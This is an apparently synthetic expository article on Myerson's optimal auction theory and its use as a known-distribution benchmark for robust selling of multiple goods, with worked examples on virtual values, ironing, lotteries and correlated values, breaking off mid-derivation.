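# Myerson's optimal auction theory as the known-distribution benchmark for robust selling of multiple goods

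## The seller's problem and the known-distribution benchmark

Optimal auction theory studies how a seller should set the rules of a sale when buyers know what the goods are worth to them and the seller does not. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) gave the theory its standard form. It identifies the selling procedure that earns the most expected revenue for a single object, among all possible procedures. With one buyer, the seller should offer a take-it-or-leave-it price. If F(p) is the probability that the buyer's value is at most p, the seller picks the p that maximises p·(1 − F(p)), and no other procedure, including haggling, questionnaires or lotteries, earns more on average.

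Sellers rarely know F, the distribution of buyers' values. Economists and computer scientists therefore study selling rules that require less knowledge, and they often judge these rules against what a seller who knew F could have earned. Myerson's formula gives this amount for one good, but nobody has a comparable formula for two or more goods, and in that setting "the Myerson benchmark" can mean more than one thing.

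### The model

Most of the literature uses the setting that Hart and Nisan (2012) lay out in full in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*. One seller has k goods, which cost nothing to supply and have no value to the seller. One buyer has a value x_i ≥ 0 for each good i. The buyer's values are additive, meaning that a set of goods is worth the sum of their individual values, so owning one good does not change the value of another. Both sides are risk neutral. The buyer's payoff is the value of the goods received minus the payment, and the seller's payoff is the payment. A half chance of good 1, combined with a one-in-four chance of paying 8, is therefore worth x₁/2 − 2 to the buyer and 2 to the seller.

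The buyer knows the values x = (x₁, …, x_k), but the seller knows only their joint distribution F. Each marginal F_i is the distribution of the value of good i alone. The marginals can be derived from F, but they are not enough to recover it, because they carry no information about whether a buyer who values one good highly tends to value the others highly too.

The seller posts a menu, also called a mechanism, which is a list of options. Each option specifies a price and the probability of receiving each good, and the buyer picks one option or walks away. An option can be a simple sale, such as good 1 for 1.50, or a lottery. *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening* (Carroll, 2017) gives the example of a 2/3 chance of good 1 and a 3/4 chance of good 2. The model includes lotteries, even though shops do not sell them, because the best menu for some distributions contains them,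 and leaving them out would sometimes make the benchmark too low.

### From menus to reported values

A menu can be rewritten as a rule that takes the buyer's values and returns an option. Ben Moshe, Hart and Nisan (2021), in *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, use a menu with good 1 at 1.5, good 2 at 2 and the pair at 3. A buyer with values 2 and 1.8 would gain 0.5 from good 1 alone, lose 0.2 on good 2 alone and gain 0.8 from the pair, and so buys the pair. Repeating the sum for every possible x gives two functions: q(x), the list of probabilities with which the buyer receives each good, and s(x), the payment. An honest buyer ends up with the payoff

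b(x) = q(x)·x − s(x),

where q(x)·x is the sum of each value times the chance of getting that good. Two conditions restrict the rules a seller can use:

- Incentive compatibility: b(x) ≥ q(y)·x − s(y) for all x and y. A buyer with values x does best by reporting x, whatever false report y is available.
- Individual rationality: b(x) ≥ 0 for all x. A buyer never does worse by taking part than by staying out.

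Any rule that comes from a menu meets both conditions, because the buyer chose the best option and was free to leave. Conversely, the seller can turn any rule that meets both conditions into a menu by listing every pair (q(x), s(x)) as an option and letting the buyer choose. By the usual convention, a buyer who is indifferent between two options chooses the one with the higher payment to the seller. A tiny proportional discount on all prices has nearly the same effect.

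A seller can do more than offer a menu, such as bargain in rounds or make offers that depend on earlier answers. The revelation principle shows that the seller loses nothing by considering only rules under which buyers state their values and cannot gain by lying. Myerson's proof replaces any selling procedure with one in which the buyer states a value and the seller carries out the strategy that a buyer with that value would have used. The outcomes are the same as before. If a buyer could gain by lying under the new procedure, the same buyer could have gained under the old one by playing as a buyer with a different value would. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, several researchers independently extended it in the following years, and Myerson developed it in its greatest generality.

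Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, points out that the revelation principle can fail when the seller does not know F, and that in some trading problems a procedure without truthful reports secures much more than any truthful one. The principle still holds with a single buyer, because the buyer's best option on a menu depends only on the buyer's own values, so the same rewriting into a truthful procedure works for every F.

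The truthfulness condition limits the seller's revenue. If the buyer reported their value honestly, a seller could charge that amount and collect the full value. But Carroll (2018) notes in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* that, in the case of two bidders, each would lie to get a better price. The figures below differ because of the revenue a seller gives up to prevent such lies.

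### Four figures and their order

The known-distribution optimum, Rev(F), is the highest expected payment E[s(X)] that any incentive compatible and individually rational mechanism can earn when the buyer's values X follow F. Separate revenue, SRev(F), comes from selling each good on its own at its best price, and equals the sum of the single-good Myerson revenues. Bundle revenue, BRev(F), comes from selling all the goods together at the best single price. The full surplus is the buyer's expected total value, E[X₁ + … + X_k], which a seller could collect only by observing the values. They line up as follows:

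max{SRev(F), BRev(F)} ≤ Rev(F) ≤ E[X₁ + … + X_k].

The left-hand inequality holds because separate prices and a bundle price are both mechanisms. The right-hand inequality follows from individual rationality, which means that no buyer pays more than the value of the goods they receive. Hence s(x) ≤ q(x)·x ≤ x₁ + … + x_k, and averaging over x preserves the inequality.

*Robust Multidimensional Screening* (Deb, 2026) gives revenue figures for two goods whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Out of a full surplus of 1, the best separate prices (SRev) earn 0.5, the best bundle price (BRev) about 0.544, and the best menu about 0.549. Neither SRev nor BRev is always larger. If two independent goods are each worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, separate prices earn 1 and the bundle earns 0.75.

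An even smaller example shows how much the joint distribution matters. Suppose each of two goods is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. Hart and Nisan compute SRev and BRev when the values are independent. The rest of the table follows from similar arithmetic, and a small linear programme confirms that no menu earns more than 2.25 in the middle row.

| How the two values move | SRev | BRev | Rev | Full surplus |
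|---|---|---|---|---|
| In opposite directions | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Independently | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Together | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The marginals are identical in all three rows, so SRev and the full surplus, which depend only on the marginals, are identical too. Rev ranges from 2 to 3 across the rows. When the values run in opposite directions, every buyer values the pair at exactly 3, so the seller charges 3 and loses no revenue to the buyer's private information. When the values rise together, the bundle is equivalent to a single good on a larger scale, and bundling earns no more than selling the goods separately.

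### What the word "benchmark" can mean

With one good, SRev and Rev are equal, so the Myerson benchmark is unambiguous. With several, it can mean either Rev(F), the highest revenue any mechanism can earn from all the goods, or SRev(F), the total revenue from applying Myerson's solution to each good separately. Hart and Nisan measure the share of Rev(F) that simple mechanisms secure. Carroll uses SRev(F). The seller in that model knows every marginal but not how the values are correlated, and so can compute SRev(F) but not Rev(F). The choice of benchmark can considerably change how well a mechanism appears to perform. In the first row of the table, separate prices earn 100 per cent of SRev but 67 per cent of Rev. Here "the benchmark" means Rev(F) unless otherwise stated.

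Some papers use the full surplus as the benchmark instead of Rev(F). *Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors* (Zhang, 2022) defines a mechanism's regret as the full surplus, which is what a seller who knew the values could earn, minus the mechanism's expected revenue. For any given F, this regret is at least as large as regret measured against Rev(F), and usually larger. With one buyer, however, the two benchmarks give the same worst-case regret if the seller knows only an upper bound on each value, as in Zhang's model. The possible distributions then include those that put all probability on a single list of values x. Under such a distribution, Rev(F) equals the full surplus, because a seller who knows x can offer all the goods together at the price x₁ + … + x_k. Under any other distribution, the expected gap between full surplus and revenue is an average of the gaps at each x, so it can't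 exceed the largest of them. The worst case for regret against the full surplus therefore already occurs at a single-point distribution, where the benchmarks are equal. If the seller knows more, such as the marginals, single-point distributions are generally ruled out and the two benchmarks can give different worst-case regrets.

Why compare a mechanism with an optimum that the seller cannot reach? The reason appears when the total shortfall is split in two:

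full surplus − revenue = [full surplus − Rev(F)] + [Rev(F) − revenue].

The first bracket is the loss due to the buyer's private information, which even a seller who knew F perfectly would bear. The second is the loss due to not knowing F, or not using that knowledge. In the uniform example, a seller who posts separate prices earns 0.5 and misses half the surplus. Of the missing 0.5, about 0.451 is lost to the buyer's private information, and a seller who knew the joint distribution and used the best menu would recover the other 0.049. Hartline draws the same distinction in traditional terms. The first best is the optimum without incentive and participation constraints, and the second best is the optimum with them. Comparing robust mechanisms with the second best isolates the difficulty of robustness from the difficulty those constraints create.

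The split is less informative with several buyers, which is one reason to stay with a single buyer. Carroll's survey describes two bidders whose values coincide half the time and are independent otherwise. The seller sells to the higher bidder at the reported value, and makes each bidder accept a side bet that pays 1 if the two reports match and costs 1 if they differ. An honest bidder breaks even on the bet on average, a liar almost surely loses it, and the seller collects the full surplus. The first bracket is then zero, but no one runs auctions this way, and Rev(F) depends entirely on the seller knowing the correlation precisely and the bidders sharing that knowledge.

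### When a best mechanism exists

Rev(F) is a least upper bound, and sometimes no mechanism attains it. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (Hart and Nisan, 2024) gives an example with one good whose value is at least t with probability 1/(t + 1), for every t ≥ 0. A price p earns p/(p + 1), which is 0.5 at a price of 1, 0.9 at a price of 9 and 0.99 at a price of 99. So Rev(F) = 1, but no price attains it. Lotteries don't attain it either, because any mechanism for one good amounts to a random choice among fixed prices, and an average of numbers below 1 is below 1.

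The problem in this example comes from the infinite mean. In the same paper (current version January 2026), Hart and Nisan prove that a revenue-maximising mechanism exists whenever the expected values are finite, for any number of goods and any correlation between their values. Special cases were already known. Carroll had pointed to a 1996 theorem by Balder that covers a compact set of possible buyers, which for sellers of goods means bounded values, and Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos later proved existence for bounded values with smooth densities. Hart and Nisan's short proof also covers unbounded values.

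The proof works with the buyer's payoff function b instead of the menu. In any mechanism worth considering, b starts at zero, is convex, and rises with each good's value at a rate between 0 and 1, because that rate is the probability of receiving the good. Take a sequence of mechanisms whose revenues approach Rev(F). Because their payoff functions have these properties, some subsequence converges at every point, and the limit is also the payoff function of some mechanism. No revenue is lost in the limit because payments never exceed the buyer's total value, which has a finite mean, so revenue cannot come increasingly from ever rarer buyers with ever higher values. In the counterexample, revenue is lost in this way. A price of n gives the buyer a payoff of max(x − n, 0), which shrinks to zero at every x as n grows, so the limiting mechanism never sells anything and earns nothing, even though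 the revenues in the sequence approach 1.

A finite mean is sufficient but not necessary for an optimum to exist. Under the equal-revenue distribution, the value is at least p with probability 1/p for every p ≥ 1. Every price from 1 upwards therefore earns exactly 1, so an optimum exists even though the expected value is infinite. Every mechanism earns a zero fraction of the full surplus in this case, which is an argument for using Rev(F) as the benchmark when values have long tails. But Rev(F) can be infinite too. Ben Moshe and colleagues show that, for any number of goods greater than one, there are distributions with infinite Rev(F) for which the revenues from selling the goods separately and as a bundle are both bounded. This can't happen when expected values are finite, because Rev(F) never exceeds the full surplus.

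### Selling without knowing F

Robust selling is the study of how firms should sell when, as Deb remarks is the case in practice, they do not know the precise joint distribution of their buyers' values. The seller starts from an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution considered possible but assigns them no probabilities, and judges each mechanism by its performance under the worst distribution in the set. In the older theory, as Carroll explains, the designer has a probabilistic belief about everything she does not know. The ambiguity set reflects what the seller does know. In Carroll's model it contains every joint distribution with the given marginals, and in Zhang's it contains every distribution within the upper bounds. *Robust Optimality of Bundling Goods Beyond Finite Variance* (2025) assumes independent goods, each with a known mean and a known mean absolute deviation (the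 average distance from the mean), and models the problem as a game in which the seller chooses a mechanism and an adversarial Nature then chooses the distributions. The larger the set, the less revenue the seller can guarantee. If she knows only upper bounds, the buyer may value everything at zero, so no mechanism guarantees any revenue. The known-distribution benchmark is useful here because the seller can also score a mechanism by its share of Rev(F) or its shortfall from it. Both measures account for "what would have been possible", in the words of *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024). The choice of ambiguity set is also open to dispute. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) proposes doing without one by having the seller fix a revenue target and minimise the worst shortfall from it across all distributions.

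## Selling one good: virtual values and the monopoly price

A few steps prove that no procedure for selling one good to a single buyer earns more than the best posted price. Most attempts to bound the revenue from several goods begin with the same steps. Myerson worked through them for any number of bidders, but they are shorter with one buyer.

### How truthfulness fixes the payments

Let the buyer's value v lie between 0 and some upper limit, with distribution F and density f. A buyer who reports v truthfully gets a payoff of b(v) = v·q(v) − s(v), where q(v) is the probability of a sale and s(v) is the payment.

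Take two possible values, w < v. A buyer with the higher value v who reports w gets the same deal as an honest w buyer, except that the chance of the good is worth more to her. Her payoff from the lie is b(w) + (v − w)·q(w), and incentive compatibility requires b(v) to be at least that large. The opposite lie, where the w buyer reports v, gives a second inequality. Put together, they read

(v − w)·q(w) ≤ b(v) − b(w) ≤ (v − w)·q(v).

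Comparing the two ends shows that q(w) ≤ q(v), so the chance of a sale can never fall as the value rises. Letting w approach v shows that the buyer's payoff grows at rate q(v). Adding up these increases from zero gives the envelope formula:

b(v) = b(0) + ∫₀ᵛ q(t) dt, and therefore s(v) = v·q(v) − ∫₀ᵛ q(t) dt − b(0).

The seller sets b(0) = 0, because a positive b(0) would raise every buyer's payoff at her expense and individual rationality rules out a negative one. Her only remaining choice is q, the chance of sale at each value. Any q that never decreases as value rises will work, because the envelope formula gives payments that make honesty optimal. Myerson's revenue-equivalence theorem is a corollary. Two selling procedures that allocate the good in the same way and leave the lowest type with the same payoff earn the same revenue on average, even if their rules differ in other ways.

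The integral in the formula is the part of the value that the buyer keeps. It depends on how often the seller serves buyers with *lower* values, which is what makes the seller's problem difficult. Hartline (2013) points out in the textbook chapter *Optimal Mechanisms* that a price of 0.2 is ideal for the seller when the buyer values the good at 0.2, and a price of 0.7 when the buyer values it at 0.7, but no single mechanism is ideal in both cases. The seller has to trade off one case against the other, using F to weight them.

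### Virtual value

Expected revenue is the average of s(v) over F:

∫ v·q(v)·f(v) dv − ∫ [∫₀ᵛ q(t) dt]·f(v) dv.

The second term counts q(t) once for every buyer whose value exceeds t. Integrating it by parts turns it into ∫ q(t)·(1 − F(t)) dt. (Brown University's *Myerson’s Optimal Auction Design* (2025), a set of lecture notes, goes through an equivalent calculation line by line.) Collecting terms gives

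expected revenue = ∫ q(v)·φ(v)·f(v) dv, where φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The function φ is the virtual value. To see where the subtracted term comes from, suppose the seller raises the chance of sale by a small amount δ for buyers with values between v and v + dv. They make up a share f(v)dv of all buyers, and each pays about v·δ more. But buyers with higher values could now gain more by imitating them, so the seller must let each of those buyers keep an extra δ·dv. They make up a share 1 − F(v) of all buyers, so the seller loses (1 − F(v))·δ·dv. Dividing the net gain by δ·f(v)dv gives φ(v).

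The seller's objective no longer contains payments. She maximises the expected virtual value of the buyers she serves, which she can do separately for each value v by selling if φ(v) is positive and refusing if it is negative. When F is regular, φ never falls, so she serves exactly the buyers with values above some cutoff r where φ reaches zero. The chance of sale jumps from 0 to 1 at r, so by the envelope formula every buyer above r pays v − (v − r) = r, which is the same as posting a price of r. Generalised virtual values can be used in a similar way with several goods, but they are much harder to find.

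For a value uniform on [0,1], F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so φ(v) = 2v − 1 and the cutoff is 1/2. At a price of 1/2, the seller sells half the time and earns 1/4 on average. Integrating 2v − 1 over the values at which she sells, from 1/2 to 1, also gives 1/4. The full surplus is 1/2, so she misses another 1/4. Half of that, 1/8, stays with buyers who would have paid more than 1/2. The other 1/8 is lost because buyers worth less than 1/2 go without a good that costs nothing to supply. The seller accepts this loss because, as Myerson notes, if she always sold, no buyer would admit to more than a tiny value and she would earn nothing.

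### The revenue curve

Economists had been solving a version of this problem for decades as monopoly pricing. In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, Bulow and Roberts (1989) replaced the single buyer whose value is uncertain with a market of many buyers. F(v) is then the share of buyers with values up to v, and the probability of a sale becomes the quantity sold.

Write z = 1 − F(p) for the probability of sale at price p, and p(z) for the price that sells with probability z. The revenue curve is R(z) = z·p(z). Its slope is marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling slightly more often:

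R′(z) = p(z) + z·p′(z) = p − (1 − F(p))/f(p) = φ(p).

The virtual value of a buyer is the marginal revenue from extending sales to that buyer. A monopolist with no production costs sells until marginal revenue falls to zero, just as Myerson's seller serves buyers until virtual value falls to zero. If supplying the good costs c, both stop when marginal revenue, or equivalently virtual value, falls to c. For the uniform buyer, p(z) = 1 − z and R(z) = z − z², which peaks at z = 1/2.

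Regularity means that the virtual value never falls as v rises. This holds exactly when R′ never rises as z rises, that is, when the revenue curve is concave.

### A buyer with two humps

Hartline's standard example of an irregular distribution is a buyer whose value is uniform on [0,3] with probability 3/4 and uniform on (3,8] with probability 1/4. One can picture a large group of casual customers and a small group of keen ones. The density is 1/4 in the lower range and 1/20 in the upper range, which gives

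φ(v) = 2v − 4 for v up to 3, and φ(v) = 2v − 8 for v above 3.

The virtual value rises from −4 to 2, drops to −2 as v passes 3, and then rises to 8. It crosses zero from below at v = 2 and v = 4, and revenue has a local peak at each of these prices.

| Price | Probability of sale | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

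The best price is 2, with revenue 1. The virtual value φ is positive only for values from 2 to 3 and from 4 up. Selling only to buyers with those values would give an expected virtual value of 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05, but the seller can't do this because a buyer with value 3.5 would claim a value of 2.5 and get the good. The chance of sale must not fall as the value rises, so a seller who serves a buyer with value 2.5 must also serve one with value 3.5. Including the values between 3 and 4 lowers the total by 0.05, which brings revenue back to 1.

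Ironing builds this constraint into the virtual value. Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) replaces the revenue curve R with the lowest concave curve that is never below it, and defines the ironed virtual value as the slope of the new curve. Where R has a dip, the new curve spans it with a straight line, so the ironed virtual value is constant there.

In the example, R(z) = 8z − 20z² for z up to 1/4 and R(z) = 4z − 4z² beyond that. The bridge must be tangent to the first piece at some z₁ and to the second at some z₂. Equal slopes require 8 − 40z₁ = 4 − 8z₂, and equal intercepts on the vertical axis require 20z₁² = 4z₂². The solution is z₁ ≈ 0.181 and z₂ ≈ 0.405, with a slope of 3 − √5, or about 0.76. These probabilities of sale correspond to prices of about 4.38 and 2.38. Ironing therefore leaves φ unchanged below 2.38 and above 4.38, and flattens it to 0.76 in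 between.

The value 0.76 is the supply cost at which the seller is indifferent between prices of 2.38 and 4.38, since each then yields a profit of about 0.65. She charges 2.25 if her cost is 0.5 and 4.5 if it is 1, and no supply cost makes a price strictly between 2.38 and 4.38 optimal. Bulow and Roberts describe the same switch for a monopolist whose marginal revenue is not always falling. Ironing does not change the price when the cost is zero, because the flattened stretch is positive and the ironed virtual value still crosses zero at 2, which is the price the seller charges.

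The second peak can hurt a seller who has to learn F from her own sales. Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, study a seller who sees only the data that her current mechanism generates. A posted price reveals only how many buyers value the good at that price or more. They call a mechanism stable if it is optimal under some distribution that fits those data, and robustly stable if it remains stable when the seller also learns the true distribution on any sufficiently small set of values. Under mild conditions on F, a posted price is robustly stable exactly when it is a *local* peak of revenue. A seller charging 4 in the example could therefore keep that price indefinitely, earning 0.8 instead of 1, because small experiments around 4 would only confirm her choice. If revenue has a single peak, as it does for regular distributions, only the true optimum is robustly stable.

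### Why lotteries and haggling do not help

With one good, one buyer and no limit on supply, the seller can't profit from the gap between R and its bridge by selling lottery tickets. We can prove this without virtual values or a density.

A mechanism amounts to a nondecreasing function q(v) with values between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller instead posts a random price that is at most v with probability q(v). (If q never reaches 1, the remaining probability goes to a price that no buyer would pay.) A buyer with value v then buys with probability q(v) and pays on average the amount given by the envelope formula. Every mechanism therefore gives the buyer the same payoff, and the seller the same revenue, as some random posted price. That revenue is an average of the revenues from the individual prices, so the best single price earns at least as much.

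A small example shows the equivalence between a menu with a lottery and a random price. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] and the seller offers a half chance of the good for 0.2 or the good for certain at 0.5. Buyers with values between 0.4 and 0.6 take the lottery, those with values above 0.6 take the certain good, and revenue is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24. Tossing a fair coin between prices of 0.4 and 0.6 gives every buyer the same chance of the good for the same average payment. Either price alone also earns 0.24, while a fixed price of 0.5 earns 0.25. Feng and Liu note that the two versions give the same payoffs but the seller learns different things from them, since different menus sort buyers into different groups.

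The revenue curve R illustrates the same result. Randomizing between two prices can reach any point on the line segment joining their points on R. No point on that segment is higher than its higher endpoint, so randomizing never earns more than the better of the two prices.

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, proved the result for haggling, in a setting where buyers arrive one at a time and the seller can commit in advance to any bargaining strategy. If the seller opens high and only sometimes comes down, keen buyers will pay the opening price rather than risk losing the good, while others wait. But the prospect of a lower price also encourages buyers to refuse the high one, and Riley and Zeckhauser show that this always loses the seller at least as much as the price discrimination brings in.

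The proof assumes a smooth distribution but not a regular one. The seller's profit is an integral of q(v) times a function that can change sign any number of times. The seller wants q as low as possible where that function is negative and as high as possible where it is positive. Since q can't fall, it must be flat except for jumps at points where the function turns from negative to positive. Profit is linear in the height of each flat section between 0 and 1, so the seller can either lower it to the level below or raise it to the level above without losing profit. Repeating this removes the intermediate levels until q has a single jump from 0 to 1, which is a take-it-or-leave-it price.

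Each buyer gets one firm offer, at a price that depends on how many buyers are still to come. With uniform values on [0,1], the last buyer faces a price of 0.5. If many buyers remain and each costs c to bring into the shop, the price is close to 1 − √c, or 0.9 when c is 0.01.

Both arguments fail when the seller has a limited stock. Bulow and Roberts give an example with 20 units and a demand curve whose marginal revenue jumps upwards partway along. A price of 60 sells exactly 20 units and brings in 1,200. The seller could instead guarantee a unit to anyone who pays 65 and let everyone else enter a draw for the right to buy at 55. Fifteen buyers pay 65, fifteen more enter the draw for the remaining five units, and revenue rises to 1,250. This scheme is a mixture of two posted prices, 70 with weight 2/3 and 55 with weight 1/3. The first sells 15 units and the second sells 30, so the mixture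 sells 20 on average. If the seller had 30 units, she would earn more by charging 55 than by using the mixture. With unlimited stock, she would drop the lottery and charge 35, which sells 70 units and brings in 2,450.

A lottery raises revenue only because it lets the seller meet a limit on quantity that no good single price meets. *The Simplicity of Optimal Dynamic Mechanisms* (2024) shows that, for a seller with an inventory limit, an optimal rule needs at most two steps if the limit binds and only one if it doesn't. *The Cost of Simple Pricing* (Schlom, 2025) shows that when the seller can serve a buyer with probability at most c, the best mechanism earns at most 2 − c times as much as the best posted price, and some distributions come arbitrarily close to that ratio. A lottery can therefore add up to 50 per cent to revenue when c is one half, and the gain disappears as c approaches 1.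 Ironing also appears with one buyer and no stock limit when there are several goods and the seller doesn't know how their values are correlated.

### Several bidders

Stock is also limited when several bidders compete for a single good, and Myerson's auction then ranks them by virtual value. Suppose each bidder i has an independent value drawn from a known distribution F_i, with virtual value φ_i. The derivation above applies to each bidder, so expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of whoever wins. *Reduced Forms* (2026) traces the simplicity of the solution to the linearity of revenue in winning probabilities, which lets the seller choose the best winner separately for each set of reports in the regular case. She gives the good to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it isn't negative, and charges the lowest value with which that bidder would still have won.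 When some F_i is irregular, she uses ironed virtual values and needs a rule for ties.

If all the bidders share one regular distribution, the highest bidder has the highest virtual value, and the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a minimum bid at the one-buyer price. For two bidders with uniform values on [0,1], Hartline calculates that a minimum bid of 1/2 raises revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. When the distributions differ, the good can go to a bidder who values it less. In Bulow and Roberts's example, A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and B's is uniform between 10 and 30, so their virtual values are 2v − 10 and 2v − 30. If A values the good at 8 and B values it at 17, A wins with a virtual value of 6 against B's 4, and pays 7. Averaged over all possible values, an ordinary ascending auction earns 5, one with a minimum bid of 15 earns 11.25, and Myerson's auction earns about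 12.08, the average of the winner's virtual value. The handicap on B raises revenue because it stops a bidder who may value the good at 30 from winning at a low price.

### When F is slightly wrong

Every result so far assumes that the seller has the right F. Myerson warned of "garbage-in, garbage-out" in his paper. He also pointed out that the payment rule keeps truth-telling optimal whatever the densities are, so an error in F does not make bidders dishonest and harms only revenue.

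An error in F that shifts values only slightly can lose the seller all her revenue. A seller who is sure that the buyer's value is 1 charges 1. If the value is really 0.99, she sells nothing, although a seller who knew F would have earned 0.99. Pricing slightly too low loses much less. A price of 0.98 sells in both cases, giving up 2 per cent of revenue if the value is 1 and about 1 per cent if it is 0.99.

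Pricing errors lose less revenue when the distribution is smoother. If the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1], a price of 0.55 instead of 0.5 earns 0.2475, a loss of 1 per cent, because revenue is nearly flat around its peak. Even a large error can lose little revenue, as in the two-hump example, where the best price jumps from 2.4 to 4 as the share of keen customers passes 3/8. A seller who estimates that share at 0.38 when it is really 0.37 charges 4 instead of about 2.4, but she loses only about half a per cent because the two peaks are almost equally high at that point. Errors are dangerous when the price is set right at the edge of a large cluster of buyers.

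A seller with several bidders may know each bidder's distribution exactly and still be wrong to assume that their values are independent. *On Robustness to k-wise Independence of Optimal Bayesian Mechanisms* (Gravin and Wang, 2024) studies this case. Its example is an advertising platform with a great deal of past data, which can check that the values of every two bidders are uncorrelated. Even perfect results from that check would establish at most pairwise independence, meaning that any two values are independent of each other. Myerson's auction assumes mutual independence, meaning that no combination of bidders' values carries information about the rest. Gravin and Wang expected this difference to be harmless but found a counterexample.

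Gravin and Wang's example has n small bidders and one large one. Each small bidder values the good at 1 with probability 1/n, and otherwise at something between 1/n and 1. The large bidder values it at n² with probability 1/n, and otherwise at something between n and n². The distributions are chosen so that virtual values are zero below the top value, and a tiny ε is then added to the large bidder's value to break ties. A small bidder with value 1 has a virtual value of 1, while the large bidder has a virtual value of only ε unless its value is n². When the large bidder's value is below n², Myerson's auction therefore sells to a small bidder with value 1, for a payment of 1, even though the large bidder would pay at least n.

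Under mutual independence this is a good policy. Often no small bidder is worth 1, and the large bidder then pays n. When the large bidder is worth n² and some small bidder is worth 1, the large bidder pays n². Average revenue is at least n. But the following joint distribution has the same marginals and is pairwise independent:

| Probability | Large bidder | Small bidders | Revenue, ignoring ε |
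|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | Worth n² | All worth 1 | n² |
| 1/n − 1/n² | Worth n² | All worth less than 1 | n |
| 1 − 1/n | Worth less than n² | Exactly one worth 1 | 1 |

Any two small bidders both value the good at 1 only in the first row, which has probability 1/n², as independence requires. The same holds for the large bidder paired with any small one. But whenever the large bidder values the good at less than n², one small bidder is always willing to buy it for 1. Average revenue is therefore below 3, even with 100 small bidders, when the seller expects at least 100.

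The collapse requires both bidders with different distributions and values that are only pairwise independent. If every three values are independent, Gravin and Wang prove that Myerson's auction keeps a constant fraction of its revenue, though the constant in their proof is as low as 1/64. If the bidders share one regular distribution, pairwise independence is enough, and revenue falls by a factor of at most 2.63. A second-price auction with the same minimum bid for every bidder also keeps a constant fraction of its own revenue under pairwise independence, for any regular distributions. In the counterexample, a minimum bid of n² + ε sells only to the large bidder, with probability 1/n, and earns about n under either joint distribution.

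## Selling several goods: what the best menu looks like

The one-good solution relies on a buyer with a higher value always being keener to buy. With two goods, buyers can't always be ranked this way. A buyer who values the goods at (3, 1) is neither keener nor less keen than one who values them at (1, 3), so the types don't form a single line from lowest to highest.

### Why the one-good method stops working

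Take three buyers: A with values (1, 1), B with values (2, 1) and C with values (1, 2). Suppose the seller wants to give A good 1, B both goods and C nothing. She can keep any two of them honest:

- A and B both value good 2 at 1, so the pair must cost exactly 1 more than good 1.
- A and C both value good 1 at 1, so good 1 must cost exactly 1 more than nothing.
- B and C both value the pair at 3, so the pair must cost exactly 3 more than nothing.

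The first two conditions make the pair of goods cost 2 more than getting nothing, which contradicts the third. So no payments keep all three buyers honest, even though every pair of buyers passes the test. With only one good, checking pairs of buyers is enough.

Rochet's condition from 1987 covers the general case. Take any list of types x₁, x₂, …, x_m. A buyer of type x₂ who reports x₁ gets b(x₁) + q(x₁)·(x₂ − x₁), and honesty requires b(x₂) to be at least that large. Writing the same inequality for each type and its successor, with x₁ following x_m, and adding them all up cancels the payoffs and leaves

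q(x₁)·(x₂ − x₁) + q(x₂)·(x₃ − x₂) + … + q(x_m)·(x₁ − x_m) ≤ 0.

The seller can find payments that support an allocation rule q exactly when this condition holds for every cycle of types. In the example, the sum for the cycle A, B, C is 1.

Equivalently, the buyer's payoff b is a convex function whose slope in each good's value is the chance of receiving that good. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, explain why Myerson's next step then fails. The seller can't choose the chances q freely, because most choices are not the slopes of any function. For q to be valid, the payoff gained between (0, 0) and (1, 1) has to be the same whichever value rises first. Even for a valid q, infinitely many paths lead to each type, so there are infinitely many ways to express what that type keeps in terms of the types below it, and no obvious virtual value. In a related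 model, where a firm sells products of varying quality, they also find that the convexity condition usually binds even for very regular distributions. With one good, regularity lets the seller ignore the corresponding condition.

No one knows in advance, either, which temptations to lie will constrain the seller. With one good, only the temptation to imitate a buyer with the next lower value matters. *Maximal revenue with multiple goods* (Hart and Reny, 2015) gives an example with three equally likely buyers, who value the two goods at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3). The best menu offers a half chance of good 1 for 0.5, good 2 for 2 and the pair for 5. The buyers take these options in that order, and average revenue is 2.5. The (3, 3) buyer would get a payoff of exactly 1 from any of the three options, so two temptations constrain the seller at once.

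The lottery is worthwhile because the (3, 3) buyer is also tempted by good 2. If the seller replaced the lottery with good 1 for certain at a price of 1, the (3, 3) buyer could gain 2 from it, so the price of the pair would have to fall to 4. If she dropped the lottery, she still couldn't charge more than 5 for the pair, because the (3, 3) buyer would switch to good 2. Either change reduces revenue to 7/3, whereas with one good, at least one of the two simpler menus would do as well as the lottery.

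Economists took some time to accept that lotteries were needed. According to Hart and Nisan, McAfee and McMillan published conditions in 1988 under which the best menu would contain no lotteries. Thanassoulis, and then Manelli and Vincent, found an error in the proof and gave counterexamples.

### Two goods with uniform values

Suppose the two values, x₁ and x₂, are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The best separate prices are 1/2 each, which earn 0.5 in total. If the seller instead offers only the bundle at a price p ≤ 1, buyers with x₁ + x₂ < p refuse. These buyers form a triangle of area p²/2, so revenue is p − p³/2, which is highest at p = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. Two thirds of buyers then buy, and revenue is about 0.544.

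The seller can do better by offering both kinds of sale. Let p₁ be the price of either good alone, p₂ the price of the pair, and d = p₂ − p₁ the cost of adding the second good. Buyers with x₁ above p₁ and x₂ below d take good 1 alone. Now raise p₁ by a small ε and leave p₂ unchanged. For good 1, this has three effects:

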